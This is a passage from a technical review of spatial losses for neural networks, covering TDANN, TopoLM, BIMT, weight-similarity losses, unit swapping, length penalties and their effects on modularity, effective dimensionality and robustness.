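| α per layer | 0.25 | 2.5, on a loss halved in size |
| Neighbourhood | 47 micrometres to 31 millimetres wide | Five of radius 5 on a 28 by 28 grid |
| Task result with the spatial loss | 43.9% accuracy | 3.075 validation loss |
| Task result without it | 48.5% accuracy | 2.966 validation loss |

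With the spatial loss, the language model had a validation loss of 3.075, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 21.7 equally likely tokens. Without the spatial loss, it was choosing among the equivalent of 19.4. Rathi and colleagues report that the spatial loss slightly lowered scores on a test of grammar and left scores on a broader set of language tasks about equal. In return, the network minimised the spatial loss almost completely, to 0.108 summed over 24 layers. This implies an average correlation between r and D of at least 0.99 within the sampled neighbourhoods.

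TopoLM's weight of 2.5 is equivalent to 1.25 in TDANN's loss, because TopoLM's loss includes a factor of one half. That makes it five times as strong as TDANN's weight of 0.25, rather than ten. Even this ratio is not very informative, because the same strength has different effects on different tasks, as it does with the length penalty.

### What happens when α is too low or too high

With α at zero, neither of TDANN's two test layers developed a map. Maps appeared at intermediate values and deteriorated at high ones. The edge-angle map in the early layer had visible structure and pinwheels from just above 0.1 up to 1.25, and the closest match to brain data was between 0.1 and 0.25. Rathi and colleagues found the same two limits in language. Smaller loss weights produced too little topography, while larger ones impaired task performance and prevented meaningful representations from forming.

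It may seem odd that rewarding smoothness more strongly could make a map worse. The likely reason is that a network can become smoother by representing less. Margalit and colleagues measured this with effective dimensionality,

$$ED = \frac{(\sum_i e_i)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2},$$

where $e_i$ is the variance of the layer's responses along its i-th principal direction. The result is roughly the number of independent ways in which the responses vary. In TDANN's late layer it was 27.8 without the spatial loss, 13.2 at α = 0.25, and 6.5 at the same α with the absolute form. In the early layer, between 35 and 50 per cent of units were sharply tuned to an edge angle without the spatial loss, but only 20 to 31 per cent with it. If this continues as α grows, fewer distinct preferences remain for the layout to organise.

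An α that works with one task loss can fail with another. Margalit and colleagues trained the same architecture to name objects from labels, keeping α at 0.25. The early map was somewhat less smooth than after training without labels (0.56 instead of 0.71), but the face map in the late layer scored 0.09 instead of 0.44, and no category patches formed. They conclude that learning without labels is important for brain-like maps. This may be right, but a comparison at one α can't rule out the simpler explanation that the labelled task conflicted more with the spatial term and needed a larger α.

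The right value of α also depends on what the network is for. Margalit and colleagues chose α by comparing their networks with brains, which is sensible for a model of the visual cortex. Someone who wants patches for another purpose has to decide how much task performance to give up for them, and the brain benchmarks aren't enough to make that decision.

### Global and local losses

The losses in TDANN and TopoLM penalise neighbouring units that respond differently and distant units that respond alike. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, call this a global constraint. They object that it makes clusters unsurprising, because suppressing correlations over long distances all but forces similar units into one place. A local constraint compares each unit only with its neighbours, so any larger pattern has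 to emerge from those comparisons.

In practice the distinction is one of degree. TDANN's late layer is 70 millimetres wide and its neighbourhoods are 31 millimetres wide, so two patches 50 millimetres apart never fall in the same neighbourhood, and the loss doesn't penalise them for responding alike. This allows the network to develop several separate patches per category. TopoLM's neighbourhoods are small, so its loss also leaves out most pairs of distant units.

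A different problem with purely local losses is that a layer in which every unit responds identically satisfies them perfectly. Strong correlations between neighbours can also make distant units respond similarly. The Pearson correlation of two units is the cosine of the angle between their response vectors, once each unit's mean is subtracted. If every neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.999, the angle at each step is 2.6 degrees. Opposite corners of an 11 by 11 grid are ten steps apart, counting diagonal steps, so the angle between them is at most 26 degrees and their correlation is at least 0.90. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, the angle at each step is 26 degrees and the corners can differ completely. A local loss can therefore produce a gradual map at moderate strength and nearly uniform responses when pushed close to its minimum.

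### Making neighbours' weights similar instead

Truong and Hasson compared two local losses. Activation similarity averages 1 − r over neighbouring pairs of units. Weight similarity ignores the responses and averages the distance between the neighbours' incoming weights:

$$L_{\text{act}} = \operatorname{mean}\,(1 - r_{ij}), \qquad L_{\text{weight}} = \operatorname{mean}\,\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert.$$

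Here $w_i$ is the list of weights into unit i, and the double bars mean Euclidean distance. Two units with the same incoming weights and bias must respond identically, so weight similarity indirectly encourages similar responses. Truong and Hasson consider weight similarity more biologically plausible, because correlated activity in the brain often comes from shared inputs.

They first used two small image networks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Each had a layer of 121 units on an 11 by 11 grid just before the classifier. For each loss they trained ten networks at each of six strengths, from 0.1 to 3, along with ten controls that had the same layers but no spatial loss. In 2026, Truong and Hasson added a larger test in *Beyond topography*. They took ResNet-34, an image network with pretrained weights, gave it a 16 by 16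 grid of 256 units before the classifier, and fine-tuned the whole network on photographs in 100 classes. They used two strengths, 0.3 and 1, with five networks for each condition.

In the small networks, light regularisation slightly improved accuracy on digits, while stronger regularisation on the colour photographs cost up to 2 per cent, with weight similarity costing more. The larger network showed almost no cost:

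| ResNet-34 result | No spatial loss | Activation similarity (0.3; 1) | Weight similarity (0.3; 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 89.2% | 88.9%; 89.0% | 89.3%; 89.3% |
| Epochs to best validation loss | 27.6 | 33.6; 39.4 | 38.8; 42.8 |
| Test images that no attack changed | 25% | 29%; 36% | 40%; 50% |
| Spatial smoothness of activity (Moran's I) | about 0 | about 0.2; 0.3 | about 0.40; 0.72 |
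| Effective dimensionality | 52.9 | 1.03; 1.01 | 38.1; 21.2 |
| The same, with each image's responses rescaled to equal total size | 51.6 | 49.2; 44.3 | 37.2; 21.2 |

**Robustness.** Truong and Hasson added random noise to the weights between the grid and the classifier. On the digit dataset, networks with weight similarity lost up to 5 per cent accuracy, and those with activation similarity lost up to 20 per cent. Weight similarity was also the most robust to this noise on the other two datasets.

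Some of this advantage may come from the scale of the weights rather than the layout. As under a length penalty, training can lower the weight-similarity loss just by rescaling ReLU units, here by making the weights into the grid small and the weights out of it large. If the noise had the same absolute size in every network, it would do less harm to large outgoing weights. Rescaling doesn't lower the activation-similarity loss, because correlations don't depend on scale. A test with noise proportional to the size of the weights would separate the two explanations.

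The results for damaged images are mixed. Among the small networks, those trained with activation similarity tended to be the most robust. In ResNet-34, both losses helped against two kinds of random noise and against a mask over the centre of the picture, and weight similarity was often best. But when Truong and Hasson turned scattered pixels black or white, the control was the most robust at four of five noise levels.

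The attacks in the table were tiny changes to the pixels, calculated to alter the network's answer. Weight similarity at the higher strength doubled the share of images for which no attack of any tested size succeeded. For the other images, the size of change needed was about the same in all conditions. The 2025 paper concluded that weight similarity gives more robust representations in general, but the later results support this better for noise in the weights than for noise in the images.

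**Localisation.** Truong and Hasson tested whether units that respond alike sit close together by linking every pair whose correlation exceeded a threshold and measuring the average distance between linked units. In the small networks, the distance was shorter with weight similarity. With activation similarity, it tended to grow as the loss became stronger and approached 5.8 grid steps, the value expected if every unit were linked to every other.

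This saturation was clear in the larger network, where almost all the units remained linked by activation similarity even at the highest threshold. With weight similarity, raising the threshold left fewer and shorter links, as it should in a layer with local groups.

The effective dimensionality of about 1 means that nearly all the variation in the activation-similarity networks' grid came from one signal that all the units shared and that rose and fell from image to image. If each unit's activation is this shared signal plus a part specific to the unit, and the shared signal's standard deviation is ten times as large, any two units have a correlation of 0.99 even when their specific parts are unrelated. The loss is then almost zero, but the small unit-specific parts still carry the information that distinguishes a dog from a car.

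Rescaling each image's responses to the same total size removed most of the shared signal and brought the dimensionality back to between 44 and 49. In a pilot test, the classifier lost only about 2 per cent accuracy with the rescaled responses, so the shared signal had lowered the loss while contributing little to the task. Under weight similarity, rescaling hardly changed the dimensionality, so that loss had really compressed what the layer represented.

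The strengths of the two losses are not comparable, since 0.3 times a distance between weight vectors and 0.3 times a correlation gap are different quantities. Weight similarity gave better localisation at every strength in the small networks, so a poor choice of strength is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the experiments tested only local losses, in one layer near the output. TDANN's late layer kept an effective dimensionality of 13 under the relative loss, which suggests that including distant pairs helps prevent this sort of collapse.

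Truong and Hasson recommend starting with a low spatial-loss strength and increasing it while comparing validation performance with a control that has the same grid but no spatial loss. They found clear smoothness even at a strength of 0.1. Effective dimensionality and long-range correlations are also worth checking at each step, because accuracy and the loss itself both looked normal in the saturated networks. Truong and Hasson also warn that correlation alone may be a poor guide to which units to prune. In a saturated layer, a correlation threshold would put nearly the whole grid into one group.

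### Connections do not enter the loss

The smoothness loss depends only on activations and positions, so a layer's outgoing weights have no effect on it. Incoming weights matter only through the responses they produce, and different wiring can produce the same responses. For example, if two inputs at opposite ends of a layer always have the same value, a unit can read either one, or half of each, and have the same activation. Two neighbouring units that each read a different one of these inputs and feed different parts of the next layer still count as a perfectly matched pair.

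Weight similarity depends on incoming connections, but it doesn't favour modules. It compares two units' weights from each source regardless of where the source is, so reordering the previous layer doesn't change it. Changing the outgoing weights doesn't either. Its value is zero when every unit in the grid has equal weights from every unit in the previous layer, which is about as far from separate wiring as a network can get.

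The wire savings reported for TDANN need the same caution. For each test image, Margalit and colleagues selected the most active units in two successive layers (the top 5 per cent in early layers and 1 per cent in late ones) and calculated the length of imaginary fibres needed to join the active regions, with the two sheets side by side. This length fell as α increased. Because the calculation uses activity and positions but not the network's weights, it estimates what a brain with such a map might save.

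A second experiment did involve the learned weights. Margalit and colleagues set the units in a face patch to high activity and computed the next layer's response, which was concentrated in another face patch. Patches in successive layers can therefore develop strong connections to one another without being directly rewarded for it. The experiment does not measure the patch's cut weight, which is the total size of the weights that cross its boundary. A patch can strongly activate its counterpart even if many smaller weights connect it to units elsewhere.

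## Placing the units when their order is arbitrary

Both spatial terms require every unit to have a position, but in a fully connected layer the task gives no reason to choose one position over another. Reordering the units can change the spatial terms without changing the network's function, so reordering alone can reduce either loss.

The best order is much easier to find for the connection-length penalty than for the correlated-response loss. In a feedforward network, a layer connects only to the layers before and after it. If those two layers are held fixed, the length penalty for placing a unit at a given position doesn't depend on where the other units in its layer are. The total penalty is then a sum of entries from a table of units against positions. Minimising this sum is a linear assignment problem, which standard methods solve exactly in time that grows roughly with the cube of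 the layer's width.

The relative smoothness loss depends on pairs of units. When it covers every pair in a layer, reordering leaves the list of correlations $r_{ij}$ and the list of closeness values $c_{ij}$ unchanged and alters only which correlation goes with which closeness. Minimising the loss then means finding the order π that maximises

$$\sum_{i<j} r_{ij}\, c_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

Placing the units is a quadratic assignment problem, which has no known efficient exact method. A length penalty inside one recurrent sheet has the same pairwise form. Researchers have used simple trial swaps for both losses.

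### Swaps during training

BIMT runs its swaps alongside gradient descent. Every S training steps, the program gives each unit j a score equal to the total size of its incoming and outgoing weights:

$$s_j = \sum_p |w_{pj}| + \sum_q |w_{jq}|.$$

It then takes the k highest-scoring units in each layer. For each one, it calculates how the length penalty would change if that unit swapped places with any other unit in the layer, and makes the best swap if it lowers the penalty.

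In the earlier three-unit layer, with A, B and C at positions 1, 2 and 3, the scores are 6, 3 and 4. With k = 1, the program tries to move only A. Swapping A with C would raise the length penalty, as before, but swapping A with B lowers it from 9 to 8, so the program makes that swap. This puts A, the unit with the heaviest connections, in the middle, level with the output.

Liu and colleagues used S = 200 throughout, which gives 100 rounds of swaps in a run of 20,000 steps. They set k to 6 for fitting formulas and to 30 for modular addition, handwritten digits and the transformer. With n units in each of L layers, a round tests about nkL swaps. Restricting the search to high-scoring units makes sense because moving them can reduce the penalty most, and a low-scoring unit can still move when it is swapped with a high-scoring one. Soligo and colleagues followed the same procedure with k = 10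 in layers of 32 units, but set the interval to 2.

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients, which are easy to overlook when coding a swap. If a swap exchanges only the weights, the next few updates will use the wrong unit's gradient history.

Swaps are necessary because gradient descent has trouble moving a function from one unit to another. Suppose a useful unit sits at the wrong end of a layer, while an idle unit sits in the right place. The useful unit carries a signal through one incoming and one outgoing weight, each of size 1. To move the signal, training must grow both weights of the idle unit from near zero. When each has reached 0.01, the idle unit carries only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the signal, but it has added 0.02 to the total weight. Because the benefit depends on the product of the two small weights and the penalty depends on their sum, the first small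 steps always add more penalty than benefit, however short the new route is.

Halfway through the move, when the two units share the signal equally, each needs two weights of 0.71, for a total of 2.83 instead of 2. If the old connections have length 2 and the new ones have length 1, the penalty must rise from 4 to about 4.5 before it can fall to 2. Swapping the units takes the penalty directly from 4 to 2. The obstacle is worse if the unit in the right place already carries another signal, because then both signals have to move at once.

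Liu and colleagues show the effect on a small task, computing x1x4 + x2x3 and x1x4 − x2x3 from four inputs. The length penalty without swaps left some long connections, but adding swaps produced a network with two parallel modules. That network's test loss was slightly higher than after ordinary training but lower than with the L1 penalty alone. They judged the structure by eye from network diagrams, and claim only that the combination usually gives the most interpretable networks.

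Soligo and colleagues measured the effect with isolation, the share of a module's total weight that stays inside the module. Isolation doesn't depend on positions, so a swap cannot raise it directly. Swaps still raised it in their grid-world networks, although the benefit shrank as the penalty became stronger. They suggest that the network had already learned useful connections between units in arbitrary places before the delayed penalty started. Moving those units together would shorten the heavy connections, so the penalty would fall more on the connections that matter less.

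BIMT can also swap inputs and outputs. In the digit network, Liu and colleagues fixed the input pixels but let the outputs move, and the outputs for 1 and 7 became neighbours, probably because the digits look alike. In Soligo and colleagues' networks, the inputs for an object's x, y and z coordinates lined up with the actions that move the agent along those axes. A program that swaps inputs has to record the new order and feed in the data in that order, otherwise the swap changes the function.

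### Shuffling before training

A convolutional network needs a good layout before training starts. For example, a layer that applies 128 kernels at 28 × 28 positions in the image has 100,352 units, one for each kernel at each position, but only 128 sets of weights.

In a random layout, almost every kernel is next to almost every other kernel somewhere on the sheet, so a smooth map would require nearly identical kernels. For example, if a unit of kernel 5 sits beside a unit of kernel 9 in one place and another unit of kernel 5 sits beside a unit of kernel 2 elsewhere, training has to make all three kernels similar for both pairs to respond alike.

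Margalit and colleagues dealt with this by arranging the units of one network and training another in the same positions:

1. Train the image network on its task alone.
2. Place each unit on its layer's sheet according to the part of the image it receives.
3. Show the trained network a set of striped patterns, choose a neighbourhood at random and compute the correlations between its units. Swap two random units, and undo the swap if the smoothness loss rises. After 500 trials, choose another neighbourhood, and continue until 10,000 neighbourhoods have had their turn.
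4. Freeze the positions permanently.
5. Reset all the weights to random values.
6. Train the network on the task and the smoothness loss together.

The third step involves 5 million trial swaps. Margalit and colleagues chose striped patterns because waves of retinal activity, which resemble moving edges, help organise the visual system before an animal has seen anything.

The arrangement of the kernels remains after the weights are reset, so the earlier work is not wasted. If units of kernels 5 and 9 now tend to sit together all over the sheet, one change to those two kernels can smooth many places at once.

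A fully connected layer with fresh random weights does not need this preparation. Each unit has its own weights, and the units are interchangeable before training, so no starting layout is better than another on average. In a network that has already been trained, the units have different functions, and rearranging them before adding a spatial loss would lower that loss without changing what the network has learned.

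Shared weights cause even more trouble for a length penalty. One kernel weight stands for hundreds of connections, one for each position where the kernel applies, and these can all have different lengths. The penalty on that weight would be its absolute value multiplied by the sum of those lengths. If the kernels were arranged differently at every position, the sums would be nearly equal for every weight, and the length penalty would turn into an ordinary L1 penalty.

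One way around this could be to give each kernel, instead of each unit, a single position, but the sheet would then no longer represent the image. Margalit and colleagues leave reconciling direct length penalties with shared weights to future work.

### A separate random layout for each layer

Rathi and colleagues had a different problem with TopoLM, their language model. When they gave every layer the same layout, the model satisfied the smoothness loss by passing one spatial pattern through the whole network, so the patches for verbs and nouns appeared in the same places in successive layers.

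The structure of a transformer probably makes this easy. Each attention or feedforward layer adds its 784 outputs to a running list of 784 numbers, which all later layers read. If output 5 has the same position in every layer, a later layer can produce a smooth map by repeating part of what the list already contains.

Rathi and colleagues assigned each layer's outputs to the squares of its grid in a different random order. If the model merely copied a smooth pattern from one layer to the next, the pattern would look scrambled there, so each layer had to learn its own map.

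They changed only the position labels and left the outputs in their original order. This matters in a transformer because output 5 of every layer has to be added to number 5 in the list, and reordering one layer's outputs by moving their weights would break those sums. Swapping position labels is always safe and reduces a spatial loss by the same amount.

The random layouts suited Rathi and colleagues because they wanted to keep the order of the model's layers out of the maps as far as possible. As they acknowledge, this leaves the model without continuous tissue. A simulated electric current could spread within one layer's map but could not continue into the next. The copied pattern might even have been more convenient for someone who wants to remove an ability, since one region of the grid could have contained similar units in every layer. But it would have been weak evidence of organisation,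 because 24 copies of a map add little to the first.

### The same network can have two best layouts

All these procedures look for a layout with a low spatial loss, but the best layout for one loss can be a poor one for the other. A network with four inputs and four hidden units is enough to show this. Let the inputs x0 to x3 be independent with a variance of 1, and place them at positions 0 to 3. The hidden units are

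$$h_0 = x_0 + x_1,\quad h_1 = x_0 - 3x_1,\quad h_2 = x_2 + x_3,\quad h_3 = x_2 - 3x_3.$$

The four hidden units form two completely separate modules, because h0 and h1 use only the first two inputs, while h2 and h3 use only the last two. They sit at positions 0 to 3, and each connection has length |Δx| + 1, where Δx is the sideways distance it spans.

In the order h0, h1, h2, h3, the length penalties for the four units are 3, 5, 3 and 5, for a total of 16. No other order has a lower total, because each unit is in a position where its penalty is as low as possible.

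The smoothness loss for this order is close to the worst possible. The covariance of h0 and h1 is 1 − 3 = −2, and their variances are 2 and 10, so their correlation is −2/√20, or about −0.45. h2 and h3 have the same correlation, and all other pairs have a correlation of zero. This order places the two units in each of the least similar pairs next to each other. With closeness 1/(d + 1), the relative smoothness loss is 1.68 on its scale from 0 to 2.

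Changing the order to h0, h2, h1, h3 puts the negatively correlated pairs two steps apart. The smoothness loss falls to 0.51, the lowest value any order can reach, while the length penalty rises to 22. The network still computes the same function and contains two separate modules, but the modules are now interleaved, so a straight cut through the layout cannot separate them.

The conflict depends on the negative correlations. If the weights of −3 were +3, the units in each module would have a correlation of +0.89. The length penalty would still be 16 in the original order, and the smoothness loss would fall to 0.32, so both losses would favour the same layout. With weights of −1, all the correlations would be zero, and the smoothness loss would be the same for every order. The units in a module with completely separate wiring can therefore respond alike, oppositely or independently.

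The reverse case is a network with a good map and no modules. One example has five inputs at positions 0 to 4 and four hidden units that each add two neighbouring inputs, so that $h_k = x_k + x_{k+1}$. Neighbouring hidden units share one input and have a correlation of 0.5, while all other pairs are uncorrelated. With the hidden units in their natural order, the smoothness loss is 0.04 and the length penalty is 12, the lowest possible value.

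But this chain has no natural boundary. Wherever you divide the hidden units into a left and a right group, one input feeds both groups, and the cut crosses a weight of size 1. This would be true even of a chain of a thousand units. In the network with two modules, a cut through the middle crosses no weights.

| Network | Order of hidden units | Length penalty | Smoothness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
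| Two modules | h0, h1, h2, h3 | 16 | 1.68 |
| Two modules | h0, h2, h1, h3 | 22 | 0.51 |
| Chain | h0, h1, h2, h3 | 12 | 0.04 |
| Chain | h0, h2, h1, h3 | 14 | 1.14 |
| Chain | h3, h2, h1, h0 | 24 | 0.04 |

### Alignment from one layer to the next

The last row of the table shows the chain reversed. Every pair of hidden units is as far apart as before, so the smoothness loss stays at 0.04. But h0 is now at the opposite end from the inputs it receives, and the length penalty doubles.

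The length penalty covers connections between layers, so it pulls each unit towards the units it connects to in the layers on either side. A module that runs through several layers therefore tends to form a continuous strand. The smoothness loss does not align layers in this way. A square grid can be rotated or mirrored in eight ways without changing any distance, and the loss is the same for all eight. In TopoLM, each of the 24 grids can be rotated or mirrored separately, so a patch for verbs could be in the top left corner of one layer and the bottom right of the next without changing the loss.

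The layers of TDANN are partly aligned because Margalit and colleagues placed the units of every layer according to the part of the image they receive. The sheets otherwise have no defined spatial relation to one another. To estimate the length of fibres between two layers, Margalit and colleagues therefore placed the second sheet to the left of the first, to the right, above and below, and averaged the four results.

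An engineer could improve the alignment between layers after training without raising the smoothness loss. For each layer in turn, they could try the eight rotations and reflections of its grid and keep the one with the shortest connections to the layer before. This would orient the map as a whole, but it couldn't line up patches that are arranged differently in the two layers. For that, the loss would need a term that links the layers, such as a length penalty.

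### Anchoring a layout to fixed inputs or outputs

A length penalty still allows different layouts if all the units can move, including the inputs and outputs. For example, if a network consists of two parallel strands, the strands can swap sides, along with their inputs and outputs, without changing the penalty. Two training runs can therefore produce equivalent networks with their modules in different places. Fixing the positions of the inputs or outputs removes much of this freedom.

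Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2025) give the best demonstration in *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision*. They wanted to explain why the brain areas that respond to faces and to scenes lie in similar places in different people. They trained a network to recognise 100 faces, 100 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene. It consisted of an ordinary convolutional network followed by two recurrent sheets of units whose connections were penalised for length.

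They also penalised the length of the connections from the convolutional part to the first sheet. The sheet's units do not share weights, so the difficulty with convolutional layers does not arise. The convolutional units had fixed positions, running from the centre of the visual field at one side to its edge at the other. During training, scenes were on average twice as large as faces and objects, so they extended further towards the edge of the visual field.

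Blauch and colleagues trained eight networks from different random starts. In all eight, the units that preferred faces gathered near the inputs from the centre of the visual field, scene units gathered near the inputs from its edge, and object units lay between them. The researchers then trained eight more networks without the penalty that tied the sheet to its inputs, and strengthened the penalty on the sheet's own connections to compensate. These networks still formed clear clusters for each category, but in different places from one network to the next. The penalty on the sheet's own connections was therefore enough to produce the clusters, while the tie to the inputs determined where they formed.

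A consistent layout let Blauch and colleagues remove the same strip of units from every network and compare the damage. Removing the quarter of the first sheet nearest the centre of vision mainly harmed face recognition, and removing the quarter at the other end mainly harmed scene recognition.

An anchored sheet may inherit the arrangement of its inputs and organise itself by where things appear instead of what they are. Blauch and colleagues checked this by showing the categories at sizes from a fifth of the image to the whole image, and the category preferences hardly changed. But when they trained a network on less varied sizes, the areas for scenes and objects became less selective on small images. Anchoring therefore works best when an input's position does not predict its category in the training data.

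Blauch and colleagues anchored only the inputs. They suggest that connections to other systems, such as language, may constrain the brain's layout in a similar way, but they did not test this. Fixing the outputs may be at least as useful as fixing the inputs for removing abilities, because it would pull the units for each output towards a known place.

### Rearranging an ordinary network as a control

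Since relabelling can lower either loss, a tidy layout doesn't show that spatial training changed the network. The scrambled chain in the table has a smoothness loss of 1.14, and putting its units in order lowers the loss to 0.04 without changing any weights. Ordinary training could have produced the same chain, and with the right labels it would look as if the smoothness loss had worked.

The appropriate control is to train a network on the same task without a spatial term, then rearrange its units to make the spatial loss as low as possible. Only the difference in spatial loss between this network and the spatially trained one is due to training with the spatial term. The search should start from several random orders, because trial swaps can get stuck. For the smoothness loss, the search and the final measurement should use different inputs, because the order may otherwise fit chance correlations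 in one batch. A comparison with randomly reshuffled units, like the one in *Growing Brains*, is easier to pass because it tests only whether the layout is better than chance.

Liu and colleagues ran almost exactly this control for BIMT's length penalty. In the small task with the four products, they included a network trained with an L1 penalty and swaps but no penalty on distance. The L1 penalty does not depend on the order of the units, so the swaps should not have affected what the network learned, apart from any mismatch in Adam's running averages. They found this network, in effect an L1 network with its units rearranged, reasonably easy to interpret, but less so than the full BIMT network.

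They also removed the smallest weights from each network and measured how quickly the test loss rose. It rose most slowly in the two networks with a length penalty, one with swaps and one without. Rearranging the units cannot change which weights are small, so the penalty must have improved the weights themselves and not just their layout, though this is only one toy task.

For the smoothness loss, the evidence is less direct. The first three steps of Margalit and colleagues' recipe produce a rearranged ordinary network, but its role was to supply positions for the next one. Their comparisons in the early layer come close to the control without quite matching it:

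| Network | Smoothness of the edge-angle map |
|---|---|
| Random weights and positions | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Trained on the task alone | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| TDANN | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| Self-organising map of a trained network | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Monkey visual cortex | 0.68 |

The units of the network trained on the task alone were not rearranged after training, so its score could probably have been higher. The self-organising map is an older method that fits a grid of new units to existing data so that neighbours on the grid represent similar things. Margalit and colleagues applied it to the responses of an ordinary image network and obtained a smoother map than TDANN's, even though the image network had no spatial training. Smoothness alone is therefore a poor test. But the method creates new units instead of moving the old ones, and its map had no pinwheels and no units sharply tuned to an edge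 angle.

Effective dimensionality and accuracy both fell when Margalit and colleagues added the smoothness loss. Neither depends on where the units sit, so relabelling can't explain those changes. This is a better reason to think that the loss does more than find a good order. Relabelling could still explain a good part of the maps, and rearranging the units of a network trained on the task alone would show how much.

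## Combining each loss with sparse weights

Reordering the units changes where a network's weights lie, but not their number or size. Cutting out a module cleanly requires few weights across its boundary, so sparsity matters as well as layout. The length penalty removes weights by itself, while the smoothness loss does not and can lead training to add some.

### L1 inside the length penalty

With A = 0, as noted earlier, BIMT's length penalty is plain L1. For any A, the penalty on a single weight has two parts:

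$$\lambda d\,|w| = \lambda y_*|w| + \lambda A\,|\Delta x|\,|w|,$$

where Δx is the sideways distance the connection spans. The first part is an L1 penalty, and the second affects where the surviving weights lie.

Someone who wants a sparser network might think of adding a separate L1 penalty of strength μ. But the sum is just another length penalty:

$$\lambda\big(A|\Delta x| + y_* + \mu/\lambda\big)|w|.$$

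Adding an L1 penalty of strength μ is therefore the same as raising $y_*$ by μ/λ, which makes distance matter less. With A = 2, $y_*$ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, an L1 penalty with μ = 0.01 raises the effective $y_*$ to 1.1. The longest possible connection is then penalised 2.8 times as much as a straight one, down from 21 times. Raising λ instead gives more zero weights and leaves the ratio at 21.

The distance term can also produce zeros that L1 would not. Suppose a unit has two inputs that always have the same value, one directly below it and one at the far end of the row, and its weights on them must sum to 1. The L1 penalty is the same whether the unit uses one input or splits the weight between them. With the same settings, the length penalty is 0.1λ if the unit uses only the near input and 1.1λ if it splits the weight evenly, so training removes the long connection.

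This may partly explain why the networks with a length penalty withstood pruning better than the L1 network in Liu and colleagues' toy test. Another possible reason is that the length penalty was stronger overall. Setting A to 0, as Liu and colleagues suggest for removing the distance term, cuts the average penalty per unit of weight nearly eightfold at these settings, unless λ is raised to compensate. A fair comparison needs a separately tuned λ for L1.

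### What distance does to the spread of the weights

Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, separated the effect of distance from that of L1 on a larger scale. They placed the 100 hidden units of a recurrent network in a 5 by 5 by 4 box and trained it with one of four penalties:

| Network | Penalty on each weight |
|---|---|
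| L1 | size |
| Space only | size × distance |
| Communicability only | size × communicability |
| Space and communicability | size × distance × communicability |

Communicability measures how easily a signal can pass between two units by direct or indirect routes. A penalty that includes it is higher for connections between units that are already well linked.

For each penalty, they trained 1,000 ordinary recurrent networks at gradually increasing strengths. These networks had to remember a location on a small grid and, after a delay, choose the nearer of two options. For each penalty, they also trained 100 spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do, to recognise spoken digits in English and German.

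They then measured the entropy of the recurrent weights. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of the total weight that belongs to one connection. Apart from a constant factor, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}.$$

The entropy of the weights is high when the total weight is spread evenly across connections and low when a few connections hold most of it. Four equal weights have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four makes up 97 per cent of the total and the others make up 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

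On both tasks, the networks with space and communicability became more modular than the L1 networks and ended with lower entropy. The more modular they were, the lower their entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. The space-only networks had the lowest entropy of all four groups, so distance alone concentrates the weights more than L1 does.

Sheeran and colleagues take the low entropy to mean that embedding a network in space reduces its possible configurations. Entropy does not show this directly, because it measures how unevenly weight is spread within one network. Counting the configurations that training can reach would require comparing networks from many training runs. Entropy also does not depend on position, since shuffling the same weights among different connections leaves it unchanged.

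The evidence about position is a correlation between weight and distance. In networks with both terms it was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, while L1 networks showed no such relation. At −0.28, a linear relation with distance accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation in weight. Some of the concentration may also come from connections between a unit and itself, which have a distance of zero. A penalty that multiplies weight by distance, with no constant like $y_*$, does not penalise these connections.

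In an earlier network with three successive sheets, Blauch and colleagues penalised connections according to the square of their length and measured wiring cost in two ways. The first was the penalty itself, before it was multiplied by its strength. The second was the average squared length of the strongest 1 per cent of connections, with each counted equally. Deleting the other 99 per cent did little harm to the main network's accuracy.

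According to the fitted trend, each tenfold increase in the strength of the penalty cut the weighted cost by a factor of about 17. The average squared length of the strongest connections also fell until the strength reached 0.1, but then levelled off and began to rise. Accuracy fell by less than half a per cent of its value for each tenfold increase.

Blauch and colleagues suggest that, beyond that point, training lowered the penalty by shrinking the weights of long connections that were already weak and by using fewer units near the edges of the sheets. Their sheets also normalise activity, so weights can shrink together with little effect on task performance. A falling length penalty is therefore poor evidence that the important connections are getting shorter. A simple check is to measure the lengths of the strongest connections separately.

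### Rescaling a unit

In a ReLU network, the length penalty can fall even when no connection becomes shorter or disappears. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c can lower the penalty without changing the network's output.

Let I be the length penalty on the unit's incoming weights and bias, and O the penalty on its outgoing weights, leaving out λ. After rescaling, the total is

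$$cI + \frac{O}{c}.$$

The total penalty is smallest when $c = \sqrt{O/I}$, which makes the two penalties equal, as in the earlier example with one connection on each side. The total is then $2\sqrt{IO}$.

Suppose a unit has one incoming weight of 1 over a distance of 8 and one outgoing weight of 1 over a distance of 2. The incoming penalty is 8 and the outgoing penalty is 2, for a total of 10. The total is smallest when c is $\sqrt{2/8}$ = 1/2, which reduces the incoming weight to 0.5 and increases the outgoing weight to 2. Each weight then has a penalty of 4. The total falls by 20 per cent to 8, but the network computes the same function with the same two connections.

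Ordinary training does not make this saving in advance. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that when a ReLU network starts from small weights, the norms of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights (the square roots of their summed squares) stay nearly equal throughout training. In the example, both of the unit's norms are 1, but its length penalty can still fall by a fifth because its two connections differ in length.

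Training under a length penalty settles only when each active ReLU unit has equal incoming and outgoing costs. Otherwise a small change in c would lower the penalty without affecting the task. This gives a quick test of whether a network has finished training, provided the network has no normalisation and uses the same λ everywhere. (The formula networks in BIMT used SiLU, for which rescaling changes the output slightly, so the test is only approximate there.)

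It makes sense to rescale every unit in two ReLU networks to its best c before comparing their length penalties. This takes several passes, because rescaling one unit also changes the penalties of the units it connects to. *Synaptic balancing* (2021) gives bounds on the total reduction in penalty for a whole network. The guaranteed reduction is larger when the incoming and outgoing penalties are further from balance.

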